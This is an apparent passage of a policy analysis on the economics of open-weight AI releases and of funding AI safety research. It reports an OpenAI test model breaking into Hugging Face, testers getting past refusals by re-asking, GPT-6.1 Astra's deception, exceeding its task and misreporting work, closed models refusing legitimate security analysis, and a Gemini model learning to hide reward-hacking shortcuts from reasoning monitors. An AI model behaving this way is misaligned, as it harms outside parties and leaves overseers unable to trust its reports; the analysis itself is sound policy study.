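European governments have a further reason to want open models. According to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), the American government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 on national-security grounds and lifted the controls within weeks. A European hospital that rents a closed American model could lose access in the same way. If it had downloaded open weights and had the chips to run them, it could carry on. Any country's open model would serve this purpose, including a Chinese one. A subsidy for a European model would therefore add something only if that model suited European users better than those they can already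 download, or if there were reason to expect foreign companies to stop publishing new ones.

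## The social benefits and harms of open release

Publishing a model's weights affects many people besides the company that trained it. Customers get cheaper answers, researchers can study the model, and criminals can use it unmonitored. A subsidy for open release makes sense only if the benefits to others exceed the harms to them by at least the cost of the subsidy.

### Lower prices

Companies that run the same open model have to compete on price. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests on to many AI models. Sixteen companies on the platform ran DeepSeek-V3, an open model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered the closed GPT-5. In summer 2025, open models cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, 87% less than the $1.86 average for closed models. The open models scored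 about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science. Yet closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and took about 96% of the revenue.

Nagle and Yue then estimated what customers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had an open rival with a better test score and a lower price, and calculated what the same tokens would have cost from the rival. Switching would have cut spending on the platform by 57 to 80%, depending on the test and on how they chose among rivals. They applied the median, 70.6%, to an estimated market of $35.1 billion and got a potential saving of $24.8 billion for 2025.

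That figure is a poor measure of the social benefit of open models. It leaves out the cost of switching, which Nagle calls a valid concern for companies in an MIT Sloan article. A business that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model may have good reason to stay with it. Most of a price cut is also a transfer from the developer to the customer. If a customer pays $1 instead of $3 for an answer that costs $1 to generate, the customer gains $2 and the developer loses $2. Society gains only if the lower price leads to more use, or if the open model is cheaper to run.

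The estimate is also a poor guide to the value of a new open model, because the savings would come from models that companies had already published and customers had ignored. Nagle and Yue also calculated how much more the existing users of open models would have paid for the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality. The total for the whole market was between $350 million and $1.23 billion. This is a better measure of what open models were saving people in 2025, though it leaves out any rise in closed models' prices if their open competitors disappeared. Both calculations omit the value of adapting open models and learning from them, which Nagle and Yue think could be larger than the direct savings.

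### Why valuations of open-source software do not carry over

The second calculation uses a method from research on open-source software, in which a free program is valued at what its users would otherwise pay for a proprietary one. If the program runs on a computer the user already owns, the user saves nearly the whole price of the proprietary one. But users of an open model still have to pay for chips. If a business pays $100 for answers from an open model and would pay $120 for the same work from a closed one, the open model saves it $20 rather than $120.

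Valuing weights at what each user would spend to recreate them would exaggerate their value even more than it does for free software. A company without a free software library might have to write its own, but a company without an open model would rent a closed one rather than spend hundreds of millions of dollars training one. Programmers can also keep improving a library for decades, whereas a better model usually replaces a set of weights within months. Anyone valuing weights also has to consider criminal misuse, which they could safely ignore for a spreadsheet program.

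### Local control and outside study

Prices do not reflect some benefits of open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that an organisation can run an open model without sending data to the developer, who can't later change or withdraw the model. Open weights also allow some safety research that is impossible through a chat window, including part of the institute's own work, although small models are enough for some of this research.

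An attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, shows how much local control can matter. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into part of the company's systems. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attacker's actions. They first tried closed models through commercial services, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. They then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on machines they controlled, so none of the evidence reached an outside model provider.

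The attacker was mainly an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company had been testing with reduced safeguards. The safeguards on public closed models therefore hindered the defenders but had not stopped the attack. Open release is one remedy, but Commey suggests that providers could also give identified emergency teams a special mode with fewer refusals and careful logging.

### Adaptation, and rules that reward openness

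Open weights also make it easier for other companies to improve a model for a particular purpose, such as tax advice. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, represent this as a game between a developer and a specialist company that adapts the developer's model. Openness, *ω*, runs from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open). If the specialist takes part, it improves the model by

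*ω* × (1 − *δ*(1 − *ω*) − *cω*) / 2

Here *δ* determines how much of the revenue goes to the developer when the model is closed, and *c* is the cost of running the model relative to revenue. With *δ* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the specialist improves a half-open model by 0.175 and a fully open one by 0.45. Openness leads the specialist to improve the model more because it makes adaptation cheaper and lets the specialist keep more of the revenue.

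A regulator can encourage openness by defining how open a model must be to count as open source and placing extra requirements on any model that falls short. The European Union's AI Act does something similar, exempting open-source models from some documentation requirements unless the developer charges for the model. The exemption works like a subsidy, but gives developers fewer requirements instead of money.

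A stricter definition of an open model can lead to less openness. Suppose the extra duties on closed models would cost a developer 25. If meeting the definition meant giving up 20 of profit, the developer would open its model. If a stricter definition raised that to 40, it would keep the model closed and accept the duties. Qiu and colleagues found that the effect of changing the definition or the penalty depends on how good the model is before anyone adapts it. Their theory fits Habibi's finding that leading developers tend to keep their models closed. The theory leaves out the damage that misuse does to third parties, so a regulator can use it to work out how to reach a chosen degree of openness, but not to decide what that degree should be.

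### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, block them, ban the customer and improve its filters when someone finds a way round them. If that fails, it can withdraw the model. Nobody can apply these measures to every copy of an open model. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but AISI notes that someone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task when AISI tested it, but the testers got round the refusals by asking again a few times.

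Attackers benefit from low prices too. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. At $1.19 per attack, a criminal could afford to attack many targets even if most of the attacks failed.

Because nobody can reverse a release, waiting to learn more has value. Suppose a release would bring benefits of 50, and the harm will turn out to be either 10 or 70, with equal probability. The expected harm is 40, so releasing the weights now has an expected gain of 10. The developer could instead sell access for a while, see how people misuse the model, and publish only if the harm looks like 10. This gives a 50% chance of gaining 50 − 10 = 40, for an expected gain of 20. Waiting is better unless the delay reduces that expected gain by more than 10, which it might, since weights lose much of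 their value within months.

### Marginal risk and the cyber lag

Bengio and colleagues mention security analyses by AI companies indicating that criminals and government-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. But a criminal who uses an open model might have committed the same crime with another model. A release is therefore best judged by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what people could do without it. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the marginal risk of another is small. If only closed models are as capable, a release may give attackers their first version without safeguards.

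AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking by matching each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and comparing their release dates. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nearly seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

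The network test is weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI used only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders. Whether the lag is still shrinking is also unclear. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag for a later model, GLM-5.3, at the upper end of AISI's range. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes an American government analysis in which Chinese models have improved steadily since early 2025 but have always trailed American ones.

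The lag gives defenders time to use closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can download similar models. They will probably need that time. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models, with their safeguards turned off, broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. This network was more secure than the earlier one, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. If the lag stays about the same, people will be able to download a model with this ability in 2027.

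### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

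Moonshot measured the effect by testing the released model against a version trained without the removal. In each task, the model received the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other open models on Moonshot's test:

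| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model is still very good at hacking. Someone with the weights, suitable data and enough chips could also train it on the missing material.

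Moonshot defends the release of K3.1 Pro by arguing that it remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. But a closed model is a poor substitute for an open one if its developer is likely to notice an attack and ban the attacker's account. The comparison with V4.1-Flash is more convincing, because people can download that model too. Even so, if every developer may go slightly beyond the best open model, the small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

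### Who gains from a release

Commey examines marginal risk separately for three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can steal a closed model, imitate it or find another. Casual attackers have few skills and mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the people who protect software and computer systems, from large security teams to volunteers who maintain one program.

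Each group may eventually find a substitute for a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. Let *λ* be the rate at which a group finds one, so that the average wait is 1/*λ* years. In Commey's model, the probability that the group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Releasing the weights helps only in that case, because otherwise the group would have had the capability anyway. If the model is worth *q* to the group, then:

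capability added by release = *q* × e^(−*λt*)

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers, who wait about a year on average, and 0.70 for defenders, who wait about 17 months. The rate for casual attackers is close to zero. If the model is equally useful to all three, a release adds:

| Group | After six months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.62*q* | 0.39*q* | 0.06*q* |
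| Defenders | 0.70*q* | 0.50*q* | 0.12*q* |
| Casual attackers | nearly *q* | nearly *q* | nearly *q* |

Defenders gain more from a release than sophisticated attackers because secrecy was delaying defenders for longer. This result depends on the rates at which each group finds substitutes, which Commey chose for illustration. If defenders instead found substitutes at a rate of 1.5 and sophisticated attackers at 0.2, the attackers would gain more from a release after a year (0.82*q*) than the defenders (0.22*q*).

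A release can also do more harm than good even if it adds more capability to defenders than to sophisticated attackers. Suppose *q* is 1, and each unit of capability lets defenders prevent harm of 10, sophisticated attackers cause harm of 8, and casual attackers cause harm of 3. After one year, the release prevents harm of about 5.0 but causes about 6.1, of which 3.1 comes from sophisticated attackers and 3 from casual ones. If casual attackers would cause harm of only 1, the total falls to about 4.1, and the release does more good than harm as long as the loss from its permanence is less than about 0.9.

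The rate of nearly zero for casual attackers assumes that no other company publishes a similar model. If one usually appeared after six months, *λ* would be at least 2 for anyone able to run it, and the first release would add at most 0.14*q* after a year for both attackers and defenders. Given AISI's lag, this higher rate may be more accurate for hacking, although Commey warns that the gap between release dates is not the same as the time a particular group needs to start using a substitute.

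### Why no release policy is always best

Commey uses a fuller version of the theory to compare four policies, adding benefits such as privacy and competition, the permanent cost of a release, and the extra protection that comes from having many different defenders:

| Policy | What the developer does | Social value with baseline numbers | Share of 2,048 cases in which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
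| Controlled access | Keeps the weights and monitors use | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first | Gives selected defenders the model early, then publishes it | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Safeguarded open weights | Publishes at once, with safeguards that skilled users can remove | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Minimally restricted weights | Publishes at once, with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The social values are useful only for ranking the policies. Each of the 2,048 cases combines values for thirteen uncertain numbers, such as how much harm casual attackers cause and how quickly defenders can act.

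The best policy depends on which problem is largest, because each policy addresses a different one. When casual misuse is very rare, safeguards mostly hinder honest users, so minimally restricted weights are best. At moderate levels of misuse, the benefits of safeguards outweigh the burden on honest users. At higher levels, it is worth giving defenders a head start. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes, since secrecy then prevents a lot of harm.

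The shares in the table depend on the ranges chosen for the uncertain numbers, and they are not probabilities. When Commey allowed those numbers to vary more widely, controlled access was best in 32.3% of cases, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%. With a narrower range, controlled access was best in 7.7%. Someone who already favours one policy could choose a range that makes it look good.

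A head start helps only if defenders use it. With the baseline numbers, a selected defender has about a 70% chance of putting protection in place during a one-year head start and before sophisticated attackers find a substitute. If defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, the chance falls to 11%, and lengthening the head start barely raises it.

Safeguards that skilled people can remove may still be worthwhile, because many casual attackers won't bother to remove them. Commey assumes that safeguards prevent 62% of casual misuse and make defenders 13% less effective. The 62% looks optimistic given how easily AISI's testers got past V4-Pro's refusals, though those testers were experts. If safeguards prevent much less misuse, safeguarded open weights lose some of their advantage over the two more cautious policies.

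### Where advocates and critics disagree

Advocates of open release can argue that secrecy mostly keeps powerful models from defenders rather than attackers. An intelligence agency has several ways to get one, while a volunteer who maintains an old but widely used program may have none. Moonshot makes a version of this argument, pointing to older systems that rarely get a security review. Many independent defenders also know things about their own software that no central team could learn in time. The companies that warn about open models also earn money from closed ones, so they may restrict access for profit even where secrecy makes nobody safer.

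Critics reply that an attacker needs to find only one weakness, while defenders have to fix all of them. An AI model can write a fix in minutes, but the fix protects nobody until people have tested, distributed and installed it, which might take months in a hospital. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that the disclosure of many critical software flaws in October 2026 was when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He took reports of strain on emergency teams as a sign that the system was working, but a critic could conclude from them that defenders had no capacity to spare for a new wave of attacks.

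Critics can also argue that society could get many of the benefits without open weights, through lower prices for closed models, supervised access for researchers and special services for emergency teams. Advocates would answer that all of these depend on the developer's continued goodwill. Companies that publish weights also have their own interests. Commey points out that open release can attract customers to a company's other products while the harm from misuse falls on strangers, so a company may publish more than is good for society.

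Researchers could help settle some of the disagreement about open release by measuring how long different groups of attackers and defenders take to find a substitute, how many people commit crimes only because a model is free to download, and how often closed models refuse legitimate security work. Commey lists these among the quantities that nobody has measured.

### When a subsidy is worth its cost

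Suppose that, before counting harm, a closed model earns its developer 100 in profit and gives everyone else 200 in benefits, for a total of 300. If the developer published the weights, its profit would fall to 70 but the benefits to others would rise to 280, for a total of 350. The developer would need to be paid 30 to agree, to replace the profit it gives up.

The payment moves 30 from taxpayers to the developer and so leaves the total unchanged. Collecting the money has a cost, however, because taxes discourage some useful work and trade. If each unit of tax costs society an extra 0.3, the payment wastes 9. The net gain from the subsidy is:

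(350 − 300) − 0.3 × 30 − added harm = 41 − added harm

The subsidy is therefore worthwhile only if the release adds less than 41 in harm. Suppose criminals would use the open model to cause 60 in harm. If they could have caused 35 of that with other models, the release adds 25, and the subsidy brings a net gain of 16. If they could have caused none of it with other models, the release adds all 60, and the subsidy brings a net loss of 19.

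The limit falls sharply if another company is about to publish an equally good model. Suppose only a fifth of the extra value and added harm then results from the subsidy, so that value rises by 10 and harm by 5. The developer may still want 30, because a model earns most of its profit in its first few months. If so, the tax cost stays at 9, and the subsidy produces a net loss of 4 instead of a net gain of 16.

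## Which AI safety research companies have reason to fund

A subsidy for safety research has to meet the same conditions as one for open weights, including that companies capture too little of the work's value to pay for it themselves. AI developers already pay for a lot of safety research. Whether a company has reason to fund a particular project depends on who would use the findings and who would be harmed without them.

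### Spillovers and harm to outsiders

People who argue that the market undersupplies AI safety often conflate two market failures. The first is a spillover, the problem Nelson and Arrow described, in which a developer pays for a finding and its rivals use it for free. The second is a harmful externality, which is damage to third parties that a product's price does not reflect. A developer may save money by taking fewer precautions while others bear the damage, even when everyone already knows which precautions work.

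In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running. This harmed an outside company, whose staff had to deal with the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face, and they also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

An example shows why the two failures need different remedies. A new safety method would cost $30 million to discover, and each of five developers could then adopt it for $5 million. Each developer's use of it would prevent an average of $20 million in harm, $4 million of it to the developer and $16 million to third parties. If all five adopted it, society would gain $75 million after adoption costs, from research costing $30 million.

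| Government policy | Does anyone do the research? | Do developers use the method? | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | $0 |
| Pays the full $30 million for the research | Yes | No | −$30 million |
| Makes developers pay for all the harm they cause | No | No | $0 |
| Makes developers pay for harm and gives one of them $15 million for the research | Yes | Yes | $45 million |

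If developers are not liable for harm to third parties, using the method costs each of them $5 million and saves it only $4 million, so funding the research produces a method that nobody uses. If developers have to pay for all the harm they cause, each gains $15 million from using the method, but none will spend $30 million to discover something that the other four can copy. A $15 million subsidy covers the rest of the research cost.

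Liability works badly for the largest accidents, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. A developer worth $100 billion would lose the same amount in an accident that caused $100 billion of damage as in one that caused $1 trillion. Lawyers call a company in this position judgment-proof. Trout (2025) estimates in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. For accidents a developer couldn't pay for, a government can instead require precautions in advance.

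### Safety that customers will pay for

Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a company's own customers from accidents that hurt third parties. Customers who expect a product to fail will pay less for it or buy another, so the company has a reason to make it safer even without the threat of a lawsuit. Third parties can't put this pressure on the company because they aren't buying the product.

False answers are mostly a problem for customers. Chatbots have invented company policies, for example, and Trout thinks such unreliability has slowed banks' use of AI in their core activities. A developer that solved the problem would win a lot of business. Developers have a similar reason to fund research on training a model with human judgements of its answers. They have refined this method extensively, and a rival that reads about it still has to collect judgements and train its own model.

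Companies have most reason to pay for safety that customers can see. Anyone can look up how often a chatbot gives false answers, because outside testers publish the results. But a business that installs an AI system throughout its operations will find it much harder to predict what could go wrong.

Customers who are reluctant to switch also put less pressure on a developer. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, 2026) quotes Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, who thinks the company's advantage is its hundreds of millions of users rather than having the best model. If she is right, OpenAI could fall somewhat behind on safety without losing many users.

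Research on rare catastrophes earns a developer little because its success is very hard to see. If one developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has halved that risk, the first has a 99.0% chance of getting through ten years without one and the second a 99.5% chance. Customers comparing their records would probably see no difference. Trout adds that start-ups under pressure to raise revenue quickly have little time for work that might pay off only in the long run.

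Exploratory research has the problem Nelson saw in basic science, because a general finding about how models work is useful to every developer. Trout sees room for such research in young fields such as the study of models' internal workings, tests for dangerous abilities, and methods for safely using a model that might be working against its owner. Some experts also want entirely new ways of building AI that would make it safe by design. These would require scientific breakthroughs, which a company could rarely keep to itself.

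Competition gives companies less reason to fund safety research that has a large fixed cost. Consider a method that costs $200 million to develop and saves a developer $1 in accident losses for every million tokens it sells. A single company selling 500 trillion tokens would save $500 million, so it would fund the research. If five companies sold 100 trillion tokens each, the total saving would be the same, but each would save only $100 million, so none would fund the research on its own.

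The next table sorts four kinds of safety research by both failures. The ratings are rough judgements that follow from Trout's distinctions.

| Research | How much rivals gain from the findings | Who suffers most if nobody does it | Developer's reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing false answers | Some | Customers | Strong |
| Containing and monitoring the developer's own models | Some | The developer and outsiders | Moderate |
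| Testing whether models could help build weapons | A lot, if published | Outsiders | Weak |
| Explaining how models work internally | A lot | Everyone, but mostly later | Weak |

A project can move between rows. If a researcher studying a model's internal workings finds a cheap way to detect false answers, the finding becomes commercially valuable. A large developer might fund some exploratory work in the hope of such a discovery, as Du Pont did with the research that led to nylon.

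### How strong the evidence of neglect is

Trout concludes that developers neglect research on catastrophic risks. The economic reasoning is good, but there is less evidence that actual companies behave this way. Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. These cases show that commercial pressure can displace safety work, but not how much safety work a company does in total, since a company that closes one team may expand another.

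Trout also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers published in 2024, in which 70% thought safety research deserved more or much more priority, up from 68% the year before. One version of the question included biased AI decisions among its examples of safety research, and another left them out. About the same share chose "more" or "much more" in both versions, but fewer chose "much more" when the question mentioned bias. Trout takes this as a sign that researchers consider catastrophic risks especially neglected.

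Some respondents may instead have thought that bias was already getting enough attention, or that it did not belong in safety research. The survey also measured researchers' opinions about priorities, not how much of the value companies capture. A researcher could want more safety work because of spillovers, harm to outsiders, or interest in the subject. The answers show what the field thought before the events of 2026.

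Trout bases the argument about spillovers mainly on research into other industries. Economists have found that intangible assets such as algorithms spill over more than other assets, and AI safety research consists mostly of intangible assets. This makes large spillovers likely but does not measure them. Trout also proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, which could bring insurers business, and works for a company that insures AI products, although that company did not fund the paper.

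### Safety in a supply chain

Companies that use AI models, as well as those that develop them, can have reason to pay for safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers' questions. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency is willing to pay for safety.

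The provider first decides how much safety training to do and then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. Next, each firm decides whether to train its copy further on its own data, and finally the firms compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of sales is:

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^*ρ*)^*β*

Here *k* is the firm's own safety data and *n* is the provider's, including an allowance of 1 for the safety the model starts with. The number *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general data suits the firm's business. The cost of accidents that more training could prevent is *b*, and *β* determines how quickly that cost falls as data accumulates. All other costs are included in *a*.

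The firms spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's total profit. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it expands and takes customers from the other agencies. Part of its gain therefore comes at their expense, as with business stealing in other research. The next table applies Tsoy's formulas to five firms with *β* = 1, holding the provider's training fixed. In each row, 100 is the safety level that maximises industry profit.

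| Similarity of the firms' products (0 to 1) | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare | What the firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 138 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 158 | 153 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 176 | 191 |

Market welfare is industry profit plus what consumers gain from buying the firms' products. When products are very similar, firms compete so hard that their level of safety exceeds even the one that maximises market welfare. But Tsoy's measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so the last row does not prove that the firms are too careful. In an extension that counts this harm, the best level of safety can be higher or lower, because a safer model has fewer accidents per use but attracts more use.

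The provider, by contrast, may do too little, because it pays for its training before negotiating fees and then has to share the benefit with the firms. Suppose 20 firms each want a final safety level of 30. Each unit of data costs 1, *ρ* is 0.5, and the provider can obtain half of each firm's gain through a fixed subscription fee.

| | What the provider chooses | Best for industry profit |
|---|---|---|
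| Provider's data (*n*) | 25 | 100 |
| What it adds to each firm's safety (√*n*) | 5 | 10 |
| Data each firm adds | 25 | 20 |
| Final safety level | 30 | 30 |
| Total cost of data | 524 | 499 |

All the firms would benefit if the provider trained its model more, and together they could afford the extra training. But each firm negotiates alone, after the provider has finished training. The final level of safety is the same in both columns because the firms make up the shortfall. The industry loses 25 because twenty firms duplicate work that the provider could have done once.

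A subsidy for the provider would reduce this duplication, but a modest one would leave the chatbots no safer, because the firms would cut back their own safety work as the provider did more. A subsidy for the firms would make the chatbots safer. If the provider already does so much that the firms add nothing, only a subsidy for the provider would help. An official therefore needs to know whether the firms are adding to the provider's safety work before deciding whom to subsidise.

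Tsoy found that larger fines for accidents also increase spending on safety, though they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee, because the provider charges the firms more to cover it. In the theory, if firms use an open-weight model that no provider continues to make safer, they have to do all the additional safety training themselves, and the final level of safety is generally lower.

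Tsoy's model covers minor errors and explicitly excludes catastrophes. It assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as developers add training data, which is plausible for bad advice and offensive language. Nobody has shown that this holds for failures such as an AI system shutting down a power grid. The model also leaves out harm to bystanders, so its finding that competition encourages safety applies only to the kind of safety that customers already reward. The finding is entirely theoretical and uses no data on what firms spend.

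### Shared reputation

A company can also suffer from a rival's accident. Bengio and colleagues note that malfunctions and misuse can erode trust in AI and slow its adoption. Developers may find it especially hard to escape the effects of each other's safety failures. A company can easily show that its model solves a problem that a rival's can't, but it can't easily show that its model is less likely to blackmail a customer, because such failures are rare. Customers who hear about one such failure may trust all AI models less.

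This gives companies a reason to share safety findings. If a company's finding would lower the chance of a serious accident at a rival from 4% to 2%, and such an accident would cost the first company $500 million in lost sales, then publishing the finding is worth $10 million to it, and it should publish unless keeping the finding secret is worth more.

The company might still not pay for the research in the first place. If the finding cost $40 million to discover and saved the company another $15 million by preventing its own accidents, the total benefit to the company would be $25 million, less than the cost, and it would decline the project. A shared reputation lets a company capture more of the value of research, but it is a stronger reason to publish existing findings than to fund new research.

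Trout points out that a shared reputation also gives developers an incentive to be careless, because a developer that cuts corners keeps all the savings while its competitors bear part of the damage to the industry's reputation. Good intentions would not fully solve the problem, because the more developers there are, the more likely it is that one will wrongly judge a dangerous model to be safe.

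The American nuclear industry overcame this problem. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, does research and grades each operator. Plants must belong to it to buy cover from the industry's own insurer. Trout considers this unusually effective self-regulation, but emphasises that government regulators could still revoke a plant's licence.

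The comparison is only partly encouraging. The plant owners organised only after the disaster. Most American electricity companies also had regional monopolies at the time, so they could help each other without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. Protecting a shared reputation also does not always mean sharing information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, other plant owners pressed them to settle.

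In a recent policy statement, OpenAI promised to develop voluntary standards with other leading developers, with or without government support. It has also called for government action to "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with what models can do. That request fits the view that voluntary cooperation is not enough, though a company may ask for rules partly because they would burden its rivals more.

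### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence that poor alignment can cost a developer sales. The company had planned to launch it in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

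On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking with them, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

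OpenAI had about $6.7 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If the new model would have raised that by 5%, a three-month delay would have cost $335 million in sales. Alignment research with a one in five chance of preventing the delay would have protected $67 million in expected sales. A developer in this position has a strong reason to fund such research, even if rivals later copy the results.

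But customers would notice these failures. A business can't rely on an AI agent that opens files it has no permission to use and then misreports its work. The case therefore supports Trout's claim that developers will pay to fix defects in their products, but it is little evidence of whether they will pay to prevent a catastrophe that might never happen.

OpenAI also chose its own safety standard, which competition could affect. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

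Developers may also invest in safety to keep their staff. Several safety leaders had left OpenAI by August 2026, when the company paused some of its training after the attack on Hugging Face. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thinks more researchers would have left without the pause (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Skilled researchers are expensive to replace, so keeping them would be a private benefit of safety even if customers noticed nothing. However, Freedman is guessing from outside the company, and nobody has measured how strongly safety policy affects who stays.

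### What spending figures can prove

The attack on Hugging Face also led OpenAI to spend more on safety, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes a shift of resources towards it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. Anthropic responded that it did not need to slow down. A developer that pauses alone bears the whole cost, while its rivals can use the time to catch up.

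Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors. This is one of the few public figures for what a safety measure costs a developer. The system covers training and tests in which OpenAI's more capable models use software tools, as well as other tool use by its Astra model. Staff have to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

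The 20% applies only to the monitored work, so if that work used a quarter of OpenAI's computing, the system would add 5% to the total. Most of the money goes on running a safeguard rather than on research, so it produces few findings for rivals to copy. The company says it will not bill customers for the extra cost, which suggests that it places a high value on avoiding another such incident. But the spending came after the attack, just as the nuclear industry's spending came after Three Mile Island.

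Even complete figures on safety's share of staff, computing or published papers would be hard to interpret. The share depends on what counts as safety. A company that counts human-feedback training will report a much larger share than one that counts only work on catastrophes. Published papers also leave out research that companies keep secret, and computing budgets understate work that needs many researchers but few chips.

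Safety spending can also rise while its share of the budget falls. If a developer's budget grows from $1 billion to $5 billion and the share spent on safety falls from 10% to 5%, its safety spending rises from $100 million to $250 million. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the risks have grown.

The share of its budget that a company spends on safety can't show by itself that the company spends too little. A developer could spend 2% and have no good projects left to fund, or spend 30% and still be turning down excellent ones. A list of the safety projects that developers considered and rejected, with their reasons, would be better evidence. Economists could also compare developers' safety spending before and after a law made them liable for more of the harm they cause.

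## How published safety findings spread and who adopts them

A safety finding protects people only if developers hear about it and then change what they do. Arrow's argument applies to the first step, since information is easy to copy, but not to the second. A finding Google published in October 2026 shows how much the two steps can differ.

### Google's finding about hidden shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this text, often using a second model, to catch reward hacking, which means earning a good score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model told to repair a program might delete the test the program keeps failing. A developer who finds such plans in the reasoning may want to penalise the model for writing them.

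*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google did this by accident, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

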